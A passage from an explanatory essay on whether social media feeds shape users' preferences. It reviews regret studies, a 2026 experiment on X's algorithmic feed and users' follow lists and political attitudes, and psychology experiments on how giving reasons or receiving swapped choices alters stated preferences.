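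It is also hard to derive one true value from these prices. The median for US users was $49, about half the $100 median in the deactivation trial. The researchers think their broader sample explains most of the difference, but the procedure may also have contributed, since one group named its own price and the other responded to an offer.

### What people regret watching

A platform could ask people whether they regret what they have just watched, instead of asking them for a price. Regret is more reflective than a click because it involves comparing what one did with an alternative and judging the alternative better. People can also report regret without having to imagine a month off the app.

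In 2021 Cho and colleagues asked people shortly after they had used social media whether they regretted it. People rarely regretted sending messages or posting but often regretted scrolling through a feed or following recommendations. In many of the sessions they regretted, people had opened the app for a good reason and then drifted into something else.

The same year, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, published reports from volunteers who had used a browser extension to flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos they flagged. The volunteers had chosen to join a project about regret and decided for themselves what to report, so we can't tell from their reports how often ordinary viewers regret a recommendation.

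*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) combined surveys with an AI analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots. People most regretted using their phones without a specific goal. On social media, they regretted viewing algorithmic content and comment threads more than searching or talking to people.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly students, for a week. The participants rated their regret from 1 to 7 after 1,445 social media sessions. Regret correlated more strongly with how far people felt they had gone over their intended time (0.48) than with session length (0.20). Five unplanned minutes before an exam might therefore cause more regret than a planned half-hour.

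### Why regret can change

Hindsight could explain some of the link between regret and intention. Ahmed and colleagues waited until after the session to ask people what they had intended, in the same short survey that asked about regret. Suppose the woman on the train watches football clips for twenty minutes and misses her stop. She may then feel she only meant to watch for five, although she had no limit in mind when she opened the app. If she had got off at the right station, she might have remembered the same twenty minutes as a pleasant way to pass the journey. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people about their intentions before the session starts.

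People's regret may also reflect what they think they ought to feel. Before the break began, two-thirds of participants in the Facebook trial agreed that people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realise they didn't miss it. Four weeks without Facebook slightly weakened this belief. Someone who has often heard that scrolling is a waste of time may say she regrets it even if she enjoyed it, but she may say she doesn't regret it if everyone in her social circle shares clips.

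How much people regret scrolling can also change with what they compare it to. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was about 0.3 points higher for sessions between midnight and 10 a.m., even after controlling for session length. They suggest that social media was competing with sleep. The participant who went back to the piano during the Facebook trial might regret an hour of scrolling more than before, because she now knows better what else she could do with the hour.

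Long exposure could have the opposite effect. If the woman on the train has watched clips on every journey for years, she may no longer think of reading a book, and so she has less to regret. A platform that removed only what people regretted might then do the least for people whose habits had most completely replaced their other interests. This is plausible given how regret works, but these studies did not test it.

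The answer also depends on when someone asks. According to research that Ahmed and colleagues cite, in the short term people tend to regret things they did, and in the long term things they failed to do. Right after a session, the woman may regret watching a silly video. Five years later, she may have forgotten the video but regret the books she never read, which a survey shown as she closes the app can't record.

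None of these regret studies assigned people to different amounts of exposure and then tracked their regret, so they can't show whether a feed changes what its users regret. The Facebook trial did vary exposure, but it didn't ask people to rate individual sessions. Ahmed and colleagues come closest, because they followed the same people through lighter and heavier days. The previous day's screen time was the most useful phone measurement for predicting regret. But nobody assigned those heavier days, and someone avoiding an essay may both use her phone more and regret it more.

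The number of days people had been in the study also helped predict their regret. In such a small group, the weather, exams or chance could explain this. But rating dozens of sessions in a week may also have changed how people judged them, so the survey may have altered the regret it was meant to measure.

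## Which accounts people follow after seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed

Following an account falls somewhere between a revealed and a stated preference, because it is an action people take deliberately to tell the app what they want to see. Almost everyone on social media follows accounts, while few people ever answer a survey about what they regret watching. If the algorithm introduced people to the accounts they follow, some of its influence will remain even after they switch to a feed that shows only posts from those accounts, newest first.

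The best evidence on whether a feed changes which accounts people follow comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. That summer the researchers, who worked without X's help, paid American users a few dollars each to stay on one feed for about seven weeks.

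### One random assignment, two experiments

The survey company YouGov recruited the participants, and 4,965 of them completed surveys at both the start and the end. When they joined, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% the chronological one. A computer then assigned everyone to one of the two feeds with equal probability, so about half of each starting group had to switch.

Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed shows what happens when the algorithm is turned on. The same comparison among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed shows what happens when it is turned off. All figures in the table are percentages from the end of the study.

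| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

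Switching the algorithm on changed every result in the table. People gave 4.7 points more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Each of these differences is only a little larger than its margin of error. An index combining all the questions about policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.09.

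That is a small shift. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 53% chance that a random person who switched would be more conservative on the index than a random person who stayed, compared with 50% if the algorithm had no effect. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, also described the effects as small in an interview for *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), but pointed out that they appeared within seven weeks, while many people have used such feeds for years. Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the change. Democrats hardly moved, although the sample is too small for a reliable comparison.

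Party loyalty didn't change, and neither did affective polarization, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party. A combined measure of the two moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations, whichever way people switched feeds. The communication researcher Judith Möller, in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, considers this typical, because media change which issues people think are important more easily than they change stable attitudes such as party identification.

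Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any political attitude. The index moved 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have moved 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. The switching-off comparison includes three times as many people as the switching-on comparison, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the null result.

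### From the feed to the follow list

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. News organisations had the largest drop, with 11.3% of the algorithmic feed compared with 26.7% of the chronological one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found a similar political tilt in data from February 2023, when right-leaning accounts appeared in Twitter's engagement feed more often than expected from their follower counts.

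At the end of the study, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants who had agreed to share their account names. People who had switched the algorithm on scored 3.7 points higher, give or take about 3, for following conservative accounts than people who had left it off. Follows of conservative activists rose the most, while follows of liberal accounts and news outlets didn't detectably change. People who had switched the algorithm off had follow lists much like those of people who had left it on.

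The paper describes the 3.7 points as a higher chance of following any conservative account. But only 556 people in the switching-on comparison shared their lists, and a yes-or-no outcome in a group that small would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The paper reports a narrower margin, which suggests that the figure is an average share: conservative accounts made up 11.7% of the accounts the average switcher followed, compared with 8.0% for those who stayed. One of the paper's charts also labels these outcomes as shares. If so, the finding describes how the mix of accounts changed, not how many people followed a conservative account for the first time.

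The researchers then looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study, whichever feed they had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had left it off. There was no such difference before the experiment. The algorithm doesn't choose the posts in a chronological feed, so the difference must come mainly from whom people had chosen to follow.

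This is the clearest sign that the effects of exposure can persist in an explicit choice. For the same person, the algorithmic feed had only about 3 points more conservative content than the chronological one, so changes in the follow list may matter more than the ranking. But the 9-point estimate has a margin of error of more than 6 points and relies on the fairly small group who ran the extension at the end.

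Suppose the woman on the train follows a football commentator whom the app recommended during the World Cup. The next spring she tires of recommendations and switches to a feed of only the accounts she follows. She still sees the commentator's posts, and his reposts can bring in many accounts she never chose. Because reposts carry the original author's name, about 4,800 accounts in the February 2023 data appeared in the chronological feeds of people who didn't follow them, compared with 7,400 in the feeds of people who did.

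### Why Meta's null result doesn't rule out earlier shaping

Before the X experiment, the main evidence on feed algorithms and political attitudes came from a study that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while the amount of uncivil content they saw decreased on Facebook. Their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

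It is tempting to conclude that the algorithm had never affected those attitudes. But everyone in the study had been using the algorithmic feed when it began. Write *B* for the attitude a person would hold without the algorithm, *P* for any lasting effect of past exposure, and *C* for the effect of the current ranking, which stops when the ranking stops. At the end of the study, the two groups' attitudes are:

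- algorithmic feed: *B* + *P* + *C*
- chronological feed: *B* + *P*

The difference between the groups is *C*, because *P* is the same in both and cancels out. The study would therefore have produced the same null result whether past exposure had changed people a lot or not at all.

Switching on X's algorithm for people who had been without it had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which combines *C* with some new lasting effect. The results of switching it off for people who already had it suggest that *C* is close to zero. If *C* is the same for both groups, which is the weakest assumption in this argument, then nearly all of the 0.12 must be an effect that would persist for at least some weeks after the algorithm was switched off.

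The same reasoning may explain why leaving a platform has sometimes had political effects when changing the feed has not. Gauthier and colleagues note that the 2018 Facebook deactivation trial reduced political polarization. Deactivation removes both the ranking and the followed accounts, while a chronological feed keeps those accounts. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) reports that natural experiments tend to find that social media increases polarization and lowers trust, while randomised trials often find small effects or none. Lasting effects of earlier exposure could be part of the reason, since many trials test changes on people who have already used the platform for years.

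Still, the two experiments conflict less than the headlines suggest. The X study also found no effect on affective polarization, even when the algorithm was switched on, so switching it on at Meta might have had no effect on that measure either. The algorithms also differed, in that Meta's showed people less political content than the chronological feed did, while X's showed them more. Joshua Tucker, one of the Meta researchers, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the results might have been different after two years on a chronological feed instead of three months. Over two years, people would have had time to drop old accounts and find new ones by other means.

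### Nobody switched on and then off

According to Gauthier and colleagues, people who switch off the algorithm keep following the accounts it led them to. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't observe the process from start to finish. The people who began following more conservative accounts were still on the algorithmic feed when the study ended. The people who switched off had built their follow lists long before the study began, and nobody recorded which of those accounts the algorithm had suggested. In Dolan's interview, Widmer calls continued following the "proposed mechanism", which is roughly accurate.

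A direct test would put everyone in the switching-on comparison back on the chronological feed for a few weeks, as in the football example, and then compare both follow lists and attitudes, because one can last without the other. People seldom bother to unfollow accounts, so someone who has lost interest in a commentator may keep following him for years.

The plan for the study also calls for some caution. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered it in advance, and the public version describes a single comparison between people assigned to each feed. It says nothing about splitting them by the feed they started on. Without the split, the effect of being assigned to the algorithm on the combined index would be roughly

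0.24 × 0.12 − 0.76 × 0.02 ≈ 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations,

which is too small for a study of this size to detect. So the main finding depends on the split. It is a sensible split, and part of the registration isn't public. But the researchers say that the asymmetry surprised them (University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) gives their account), and an unexpected difference between subgroups needs repeating more than a predicted one does.

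Noncompliance is less of a worry. The extension showed that 89% of the people who ran it were on their assigned feed, and 85% of all participants said they stuck to theirs always or most of the time. When people use the wrong feed, the two groups become more alike, which usually makes an effect look smaller. That could have hidden a modest effect of switching off, but 15% of people ignoring the instructions wouldn't reduce an effect of 0.12 to zero. The results were also similar among people whose compliance the extension confirmed.

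Möller found it striking that people who had to change feeds were more likely to drop out. The gap was small, though (22.7% compared with 20.9%), and could be due to chance. The researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have changed their estimates, and concluded that dropout didn't explain the results.

### People who had chosen the chronological feed

The more serious problem is that everyone in the switching-on comparison had turned down X's default. They were slightly older on average than the people on the algorithmic feed, more likely to have a degree (63% compared with 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% compared with 68%). The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics.

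Reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. Gauthier and colleagues give a desire for control as an example. A person who likes to manage her own feed may also be quicker to follow an interesting new account, while someone who accepted the default may rarely follow anyone. In that case, switching the algorithm on for a typical user would change her follow list less than the experiment suggests. Belén Laspra, a philosopher who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also thought such differences could not be completely ruled out.

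Most of these users probably weren't new to the algorithm either, since it was the default, and they may already have been following accounts it had shown them. In the same collection of comments, the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that the study can't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

Exposure may also affect which kind of feed people say they want. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. People may come to like the algorithm through heavy use, or people who already like it may use social media more. In the X sample, by contrast, people on the chronological feed used X slightly more often, so neither explanation holds everywhere.

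### Later work on the same question

Repeating the experiment on X today would test a different algorithm. The company has since published new code for its feed, and AI now does most of the selecting, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. The most similar later studies take other approaches. *Curating your Feed* (Gauthier, 2026), a trial registered in July, teaches Instagram users aged 18 to 35 to use two of the app's own curation tools. About six weeks later, the researchers will compare what these users see with what an untrained group sees. The comparison should show how much trained users can deliberately change their feeds.

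In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated what would happen if everyone switched to a chronological feed at once, which an experiment on individuals can't test. They fitted their model to Italian Twitter users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. In the simulation, the switch led users to spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more.

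This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that switching the algorithm off does little, because the model leaves out the process that matters most here, which is discovering a new account through the algorithm and staying with it. Simulated users have no chance of retweeting an account they hadn't already retweeted the month before, so the simulation can't show how much of the algorithm's influence would survive in people's follow lists.

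### Finding accounts or acquiring a taste for them

The new follows may not reflect a change in taste. A conservative who had never come across a certain activist might have followed him whenever she first saw one of his posts, whether in 2023 or five years earlier. She would then have learned about him through the algorithm, much as she might learn about a book from a friend.

Some of the results fit this explanation. The algorithm showed people more posts from both liberal and conservative activists, by similar amounts (3.1 and 2.8 percentage points), but only follows of conservative activists rose. Both should have risen if people simply followed whatever they were shown, so participants were evidently choosing. The changes in attitude were also concentrated among people likely to be receptive to conservative messages.

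Their opinions changed too, which we wouldn't expect if the feed had only helped them discover accounts. But the researchers measured both opinions and follows after seven weeks, so people may have changed their minds because of the accounts they had found, or followed those accounts because other posts had already changed their minds. Their values may also have stayed the same while their beliefs about the news changed because they were seeing fewer reports from news organisations. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the effects came from amplifying engaging content rather than from direct ideological persuasion.

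Even if every new follow were a pure discovery, the follow list would still depend on what the algorithm had offered. If the app recommended only football accounts to the woman on the train, her list won't show whether she also likes cycling, even though she truly wanted every account on it. The list is therefore a skewed guide to what she would want from everything available, and a feed that relies on it will stay skewed until she looks for something else.

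Researchers could find out how much of this is discovery rather than a change in taste by choosing two sets of accounts that a person seems equally likely to enjoy. The algorithm would recommend only one set, picked at random, and after seven weeks the researchers would show her both side by side. If she followed the unfamiliar accounts as readily as she had followed the recommended ones, the algorithm had mostly determined which accounts she found. If she passed them over for more accounts like the recommended ones, it had probably changed what she liked.

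## What changes when people are asked for their reasons

Telling people to judge by reason did seem to cancel the effect of repeated headlines. But looking for reasons can also change what people prefer, and people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made. So someone who realises that an algorithm introduced her to most of the accounts she follows may not undo its influence by asking herself why she wants each one.

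### Choosing a poster

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 female students. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous, and one of these was a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students, picked at random, wrote why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans.

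Everyone then rated the posters from 1 to 9. The experimenter announced a surprise gift and left the room while each student picked a poster to take home. About 25 days later, a different experimenter phoned the students to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and whether they planned to keep it. The experimenter also asked how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The researchers combined the answers into a standardised score with an average of 0.

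| | Wrote about their studies | Wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters | 7.05 | 6.05 |
| Average rating of humorous posters | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Satisfaction about 25 days later | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Writing reasons changed what students chose. Its effect on satisfaction is less certain, because the gap of 0.52 has a margin of error of almost 0.5, so the true difference could be large or close to zero. Students who wrote reasons rated the poster they were about to take slightly higher than the other students rated theirs, so any disappointment came later.

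### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Wilson and colleagues think that people often don't know why they like something. When asked, they give reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words. A student may love a Monet without being able to say why, but she can easily write that the colours are dull and a haystack is a boring subject. She then adopts the opinion that her reasons support. A few weeks later she has forgotten those reasons and looks at the poster on her wall as she would any other.

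The students' written reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 compared with 0.92), although students who hadn't analysed their reasons didn't like those posters. For the art posters, the numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20). A student's ratings also correlated strongly with how favourable her reasons were (0.93 on average).

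Writing reasons seemed to affect preferences less among students who knew more about art. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who wrote reasons preferred the humorous posters (6.08, compared with 5.56 for the art), while those who didn't write reasons preferred the art (7.39, compared with 3.63 for the humorous posters). Students who had taken more courses preferred the art whether or not they wrote reasons. The researchers knew how many courses students had taken for only 35 of them, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

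One result doesn't fit the explanation so well. Students who wrote reasons and still took a painting averaged −0.10 on satisfaction, while those who took a painting without writing reasons averaged 0.23. If students were disappointed because writing reasons had led them to pick the wrong poster, these two groups should have been equally satisfied. Instead, much of the drop in satisfaction appeared among students who had made the usual choice. The groups are very small, and students sorted themselves into them by choosing a poster, so this may be noise. Wilson and colleagues accept that their explanation needs a more direct test.

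It is also unclear whether past exposure had more influence on the opinion a student gave after writing reasons or on the one she later returned to. Cutting's students tended to prefer the more often reproduced Impressionist paintings without recognising them, and the students in this experiment had probably seen plenty of Monet and Van Gogh too. If familiarity was part of why they liked the paintings, writing reasons may have briefly weakened its influence, and the old taste that returned was a product of exposure. A student choosing something for her wall still has good reason to care how she will feel about it in a month, wherever the feeling comes from. The experiment suggests that a reflective answer can predict that feeling badly, but it doesn't show that the unreflective answer is more her own.

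### Jam, courses and basketball

Two years earlier, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had compared students' preferences with those of experts in *Thinking too much*. In their first study, 49 students rated strawberry jams that trained tasters had already judged. Some students first wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while others wrote about an unrelated decision. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* that the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.11 for the students who gave reasons, compared with 0.55 for the others.

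In the second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every piece of information about every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than a control group did, and the students who evaluated everything did worse (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009, *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*). Wilson and Schooler suggest that considering many features makes the options look more alike, because each has some good and some bad points. Being thorough may therefore not stop people from being misled by a few easy reasons.

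A student who disagrees with professional jam tasters hasn't made a mistake if she enjoys her jam. Wilson and colleagues gave this as one reason for measuring satisfaction in the poster experiment. Predictions are a better test because they turn out right or wrong. Thorsteinson and Withrow describe a 1999 experiment in which people who thought about their reasons predicted the winners of college basketball games less accurately than people who relied on intuition.

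Newell and Shanks have other doubts about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have mixed up the tastes or partly forgotten them. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to settle the matter. Students may also have matched their ratings to their reasons because they thought the researchers would check for consistency. Someone who has just typed an explanation into an app could feel the same pressure to be consistent.

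### When reasons make little difference

Later experiments had mixed results. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, asked people to rate the same things twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. They told some participants to think hard and find clear reasons, and others to go with their first impression. In one experiment, 60 students tasted jellybeans and marked how much they liked them on a line that the researchers divided into 50 units. Between the two tastings, the ratings of those who deliberated moved by 4.72 units on average, compared with 3.19 for those who went with first impressions and 3.44 for those who had no instructions. This suggests that deliberating made people less consistent and going with first impressions made little difference.

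The effects were small, and people deliberated only briefly. In an experiment with Chinese characters, the deliberators spent 4.6 seconds on each one in the first session, while the others spent 2.4. So the experiments mainly show what happens when people spend a couple of extra seconds looking for reasons, which may be about as much thought as a prompt in a feed would get. In the kidney decisions, too, people who took longer were slightly less consistent.

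Dijksterhuis is best known for a related theory, that people make better complex decisions if a puzzle distracts them while their unconscious mind works on the decision. Some of the early results, such as those in *On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (2006), concerned people's satisfaction with a choice. Newell and Shanks report that many researchers, themselves included, couldn't reproduce the basic effect, and that an experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction. Those failures don't directly contradict the findings about reasons, because distracting people is different from not asking them to explain themselves, but they do show that small experiments in this field can mislead.

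Thorsteinson and Withrow tested both ideas at once. They showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, one fact at a time. One group then spent four minutes writing reasons for liking or disliking the apartments. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people who answered immediately, thought silently or did a distracting task.

This result is consistent with the theory about verbal reasons. The facts about the apartments were already in words, so there was little the students would have left out because it was hard to describe. Wilson and colleagues expect the same for a can opener, because the reasons people give for liking one are probably the real reasons.

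Political opinions are also mostly expressed in words, and the largest experiment on giving reasons found almost no effect on them. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in Britain about issues such as the minimum wage and transgender rights. Half first had to give as many reasons for their view as they could. That half spent a median of 69 seconds on each issue before answering, compared with 6 seconds for the other half.

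Giving reasons didn't make people more left-wing or right-wing on average, and it didn't bring their opinions closer together or push them further apart. Blumenau surveyed the first 3,010 participants in January 2022 and reached 2,545 of them again in May and June. The extra minute of thought didn't make their opinions more stable, since the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers was only 0.007 higher among those who gave reasons, with a margin of error of about 0.045. Giving reasons may have helped people's views on different issues fit together slightly better, but this benefit appeared only in this sample and not in a second one of 1,438 people.

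Being asked for reasons might have made some people more favourable to a higher minimum wage and others less so, leaving the group's average unchanged. But if it had changed people's answers at random each time, their earlier and later answers should have been less alike than the other group's, and they weren't.

The difference between posters and policies probably matters for a feed. A woman may like football clips for their rhythm, their suspense or a commentator's voice, which are hard to describe. If an app asks for her reasons, she may write that the clips are repetitive and teach her nothing, and then ask for fewer of them. Her reasons for wanting local news are easier to state, so explaining them should change her answer less. None of the experiments covered here compared the two kinds of content in a feed.

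Giving reasons sometimes reduces the influence of how a question is asked. When people compare two options, they tend to give too much weight to the second one's distinctive features, so the order affects their preference. Hodges, in *Reasons for the Referent*, had students write reasons about candidates for student government or college courses before rating them, and the effect of order shrank. How giving reasons affects consistency may also depend on experience. Leisti and Häkkinen, in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, assumed that reasoning helps when a task is new. They note that it can make preferences less stable in well-learned tasks, although earlier work with their own visual task had found the opposite.

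### Defending a choice they didn't make

People in all these experiments were explaining their own opinions, but in 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tricked people into explaining choices they hadn't made. They showed participants two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Then they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most of the time, people didn't notice, and they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

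People who explain a choice they didn't make may only be polite or inattentive. If so, their real preference should return when they choose again. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 40 people and 15 pairs of faces. Participants explained their choices for six pairs, but in three of these the researchers had swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants rated both faces immediately, chose again from all the pairs in a second round without swaps, and finally rated every face separately.

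| | Received the face they chose | Received the other face |
|---|---|---|
| First rating: face originally chosen minus face rejected | 1.49 | −0.35 |
| Chose the same face in the second round | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Final rating: face originally chosen minus face rejected | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The ratings used a ten-point scale. After a swap, people gave higher ratings to the face they had rejected, and they still did so at the end, when they saw the faces one at a time. Participants detected about a third of the swaps, either on the spot or when questioned afterwards. They repeated their original choice 43.8% of the time after swaps they missed, compared with 82.5% after swaps they noticed. People probably notice a swap more easily when they strongly prefer one face, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of noticing. The figures in the table don't have this problem, because they include every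 swap.

Random swapping also solves a problem with older experiments on choice. In those experiments, people rated paintings, chose between two that they liked about equally, and then rated the chosen one higher, as if choosing had changed their taste. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen found the same pattern when people chose after both sets of ratings, too late to affect the ratings. The choice had revealed a slight preference that the first ratings missed. When researchers decide at random which face people receive, a hidden preference can't explain the difference.

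Mere exposure could explain some of it, because people spent longer looking at the face they had to talk about. Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment to check. Of 40 new participants, half went through the card trick, while the rest openly received one of the two photographs and looked at it for ten seconds. In the card-trick group, people repeated their choice 83.3% of the time without a swap and 61.6% with one. In the other group, the figures were 88.3% after looking at the chosen face and 78.3% after looking at the rejected one. Subtracting the effect of looking from the effect of the swap gives

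(83.3 − 61.6) − (88.3 − 78.3) = 11.7 percentage points.

The researchers conclude that mere exposure can't be the mechanism. But each percentage is based on 60 choices, so this difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, and exposure may explain some or even most of the effect in the second experiment. The drop in the first experiment was much larger, at 37 points, and seems hard to explain by a few seconds of looking.

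Johansson and colleagues think people work out what they like partly from what they believe they chose, much as they would work out someone else's tastes. The researchers don't know how much giving reasons adds, because everyone in the first experiment had to give reasons for the same six pairs.

### Political answers a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, separated the effect of believing one had given an answer from the effect of explaining it. In the first of two experiments, 140 people answered questions about current political issues. The researchers secretly moved some of the answers to the opposite side of the scale before showing them to the participants. One group only had to confirm the answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them.

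People accepted about half of the false answers as their own. When the researchers repeated the questions later in the session and after a week, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and the group that had argued for them had shifted more. The arguments were confabulations, reasons that people invent without realising it. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg also identifies confabulation as an important part of what causes the change.

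People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the false answers, but people more involved in politics did not. People who gave longer arguments didn't change their attitudes more, so giving an argument at all seems to matter more than its length.

This differs from Blumenau's survey, in which spending a minute giving reasons hardly changed people's opinions. Blumenau's participants were defending views they had come up with themselves, so their reasons didn't favour a different view, whereas Strandberg's participants were defending the opposite of what they had said. Together, the experiments suggest that people can build a case for whichever position they think is theirs, and that doing so makes them more likely to keep it.

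This makes it risky for a platform to tell people what they want and then ask them why. Suppose an app wrongly tells the woman on the train, "You said you'd like more cycling." She may remember that she has been meaning to buy a bike, give that as her reason, and become more interested in cycling as a result. An ordinary app's mistake would usually come from a poor inference rather than a trick, and she might spot it more easily than people spotted the swapped faces. But she may have little idea what she told the app in March, since the listeners in the electronic music study seem to have misremembered how open they were only a few months earlier. The app could reduce the risk by asking for her view before showing its guess.

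### Hearing from people with a different view

Someone who reflects alone mostly works with what she already has in mind. Talking to other people can add ideas she hasn't considered, but only if they know or believe something different. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), an experiment on opinions about campaign finance reform. Some participants read an article that presented the issue as a matter of free speech, and others read one that emphasised the power of special interests. Among participants who didn't discuss the issue, opinions differed according to which article they had read, a difference known as a framing effect.

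Other participants discussed the issue in small groups. The framing effect disappeared in groups that mixed people who had read different articles, but not in groups where everyone had read the same one.

Everyone in the mixed groups could hear about both free speech and special interests, so it makes sense that the article each person had read mattered less. This doesn't show that the groups reached better opinions, because everyone could still have missed a consideration that neither article raised. But removing the influence of an arbitrary difference in what people read is a gain, and it is close to what one would want from reflection about a feed.

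It also suggests why private reflection did so little in Blumenau's survey. His participants had to list reasons for their own view, and nobody gave them reasons against it. Blumenau notes that people in organised deliberation often change their opinions. But they also receive information, hear from experts or other citizens and sometimes vote, so he points out that studies of it can't show which part changes their minds. Druckman and Nelson's comparison suggests that exchanging different views is what matters, at least for framing. By the same logic, if the woman on the train discusses her feed with friends who watch the same football clips, they may only confirm what she already thinks.

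Repeating the analysis isn't a good way to avoid this effect. Wilson and colleagues mention another of their studies, in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once. Focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't seem to disrupt people's attitudes in the same way. An app could therefore ask, "How do you feel after watching these?" before asking why, though the answer would still reflect any feeling that came from repeated exposure.

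### Living with the alternative

Some of what people need to judge an option comes from experience rather than argument. The students with posters found out how much they liked them by having them at home. The people who gave up Facebook for a month learned what that was like, and many then asked for less money to give it up for another. They might not have learned these things by thinking harder beforehand. Someone deciding whether she wants a feed without football may learn more from trying one for a week than from writing a paragraph about it.

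Time helps less reliably. In the poster experiment, people's usual taste seems to have returned within a few weeks. In the political experiments, attitudes people had acquired from false answers were still there after a week. Johansson and colleagues also describe research by Tali Sharot's group in which people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations shown on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, but people rated the destinations they believed they had chosen more highly, and some of the changes lasted up to three years.

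These results come from very different tasks, so the intervals aren't directly comparable. One plausible explanation for the difference is that someone with a poster on her wall has repeated chances to find out whether she likes it. Someone who wrongly believes that she supports a policy, or that she would like a holiday she never takes, may go months without encountering anything that tests the belief.

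To use both time and experience, a platform could ask people for their reasons, change their feeds for two weeks, and then ask whether they like the result without mentioning those reasons. That might identify some choices people later regret, like the cat posters. However, two weeks with less football could change how much the woman on the train likes football, so her second answer would depend partly on the feed her first answer produced.

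## Compass: asking for reflective preferences inside the feed

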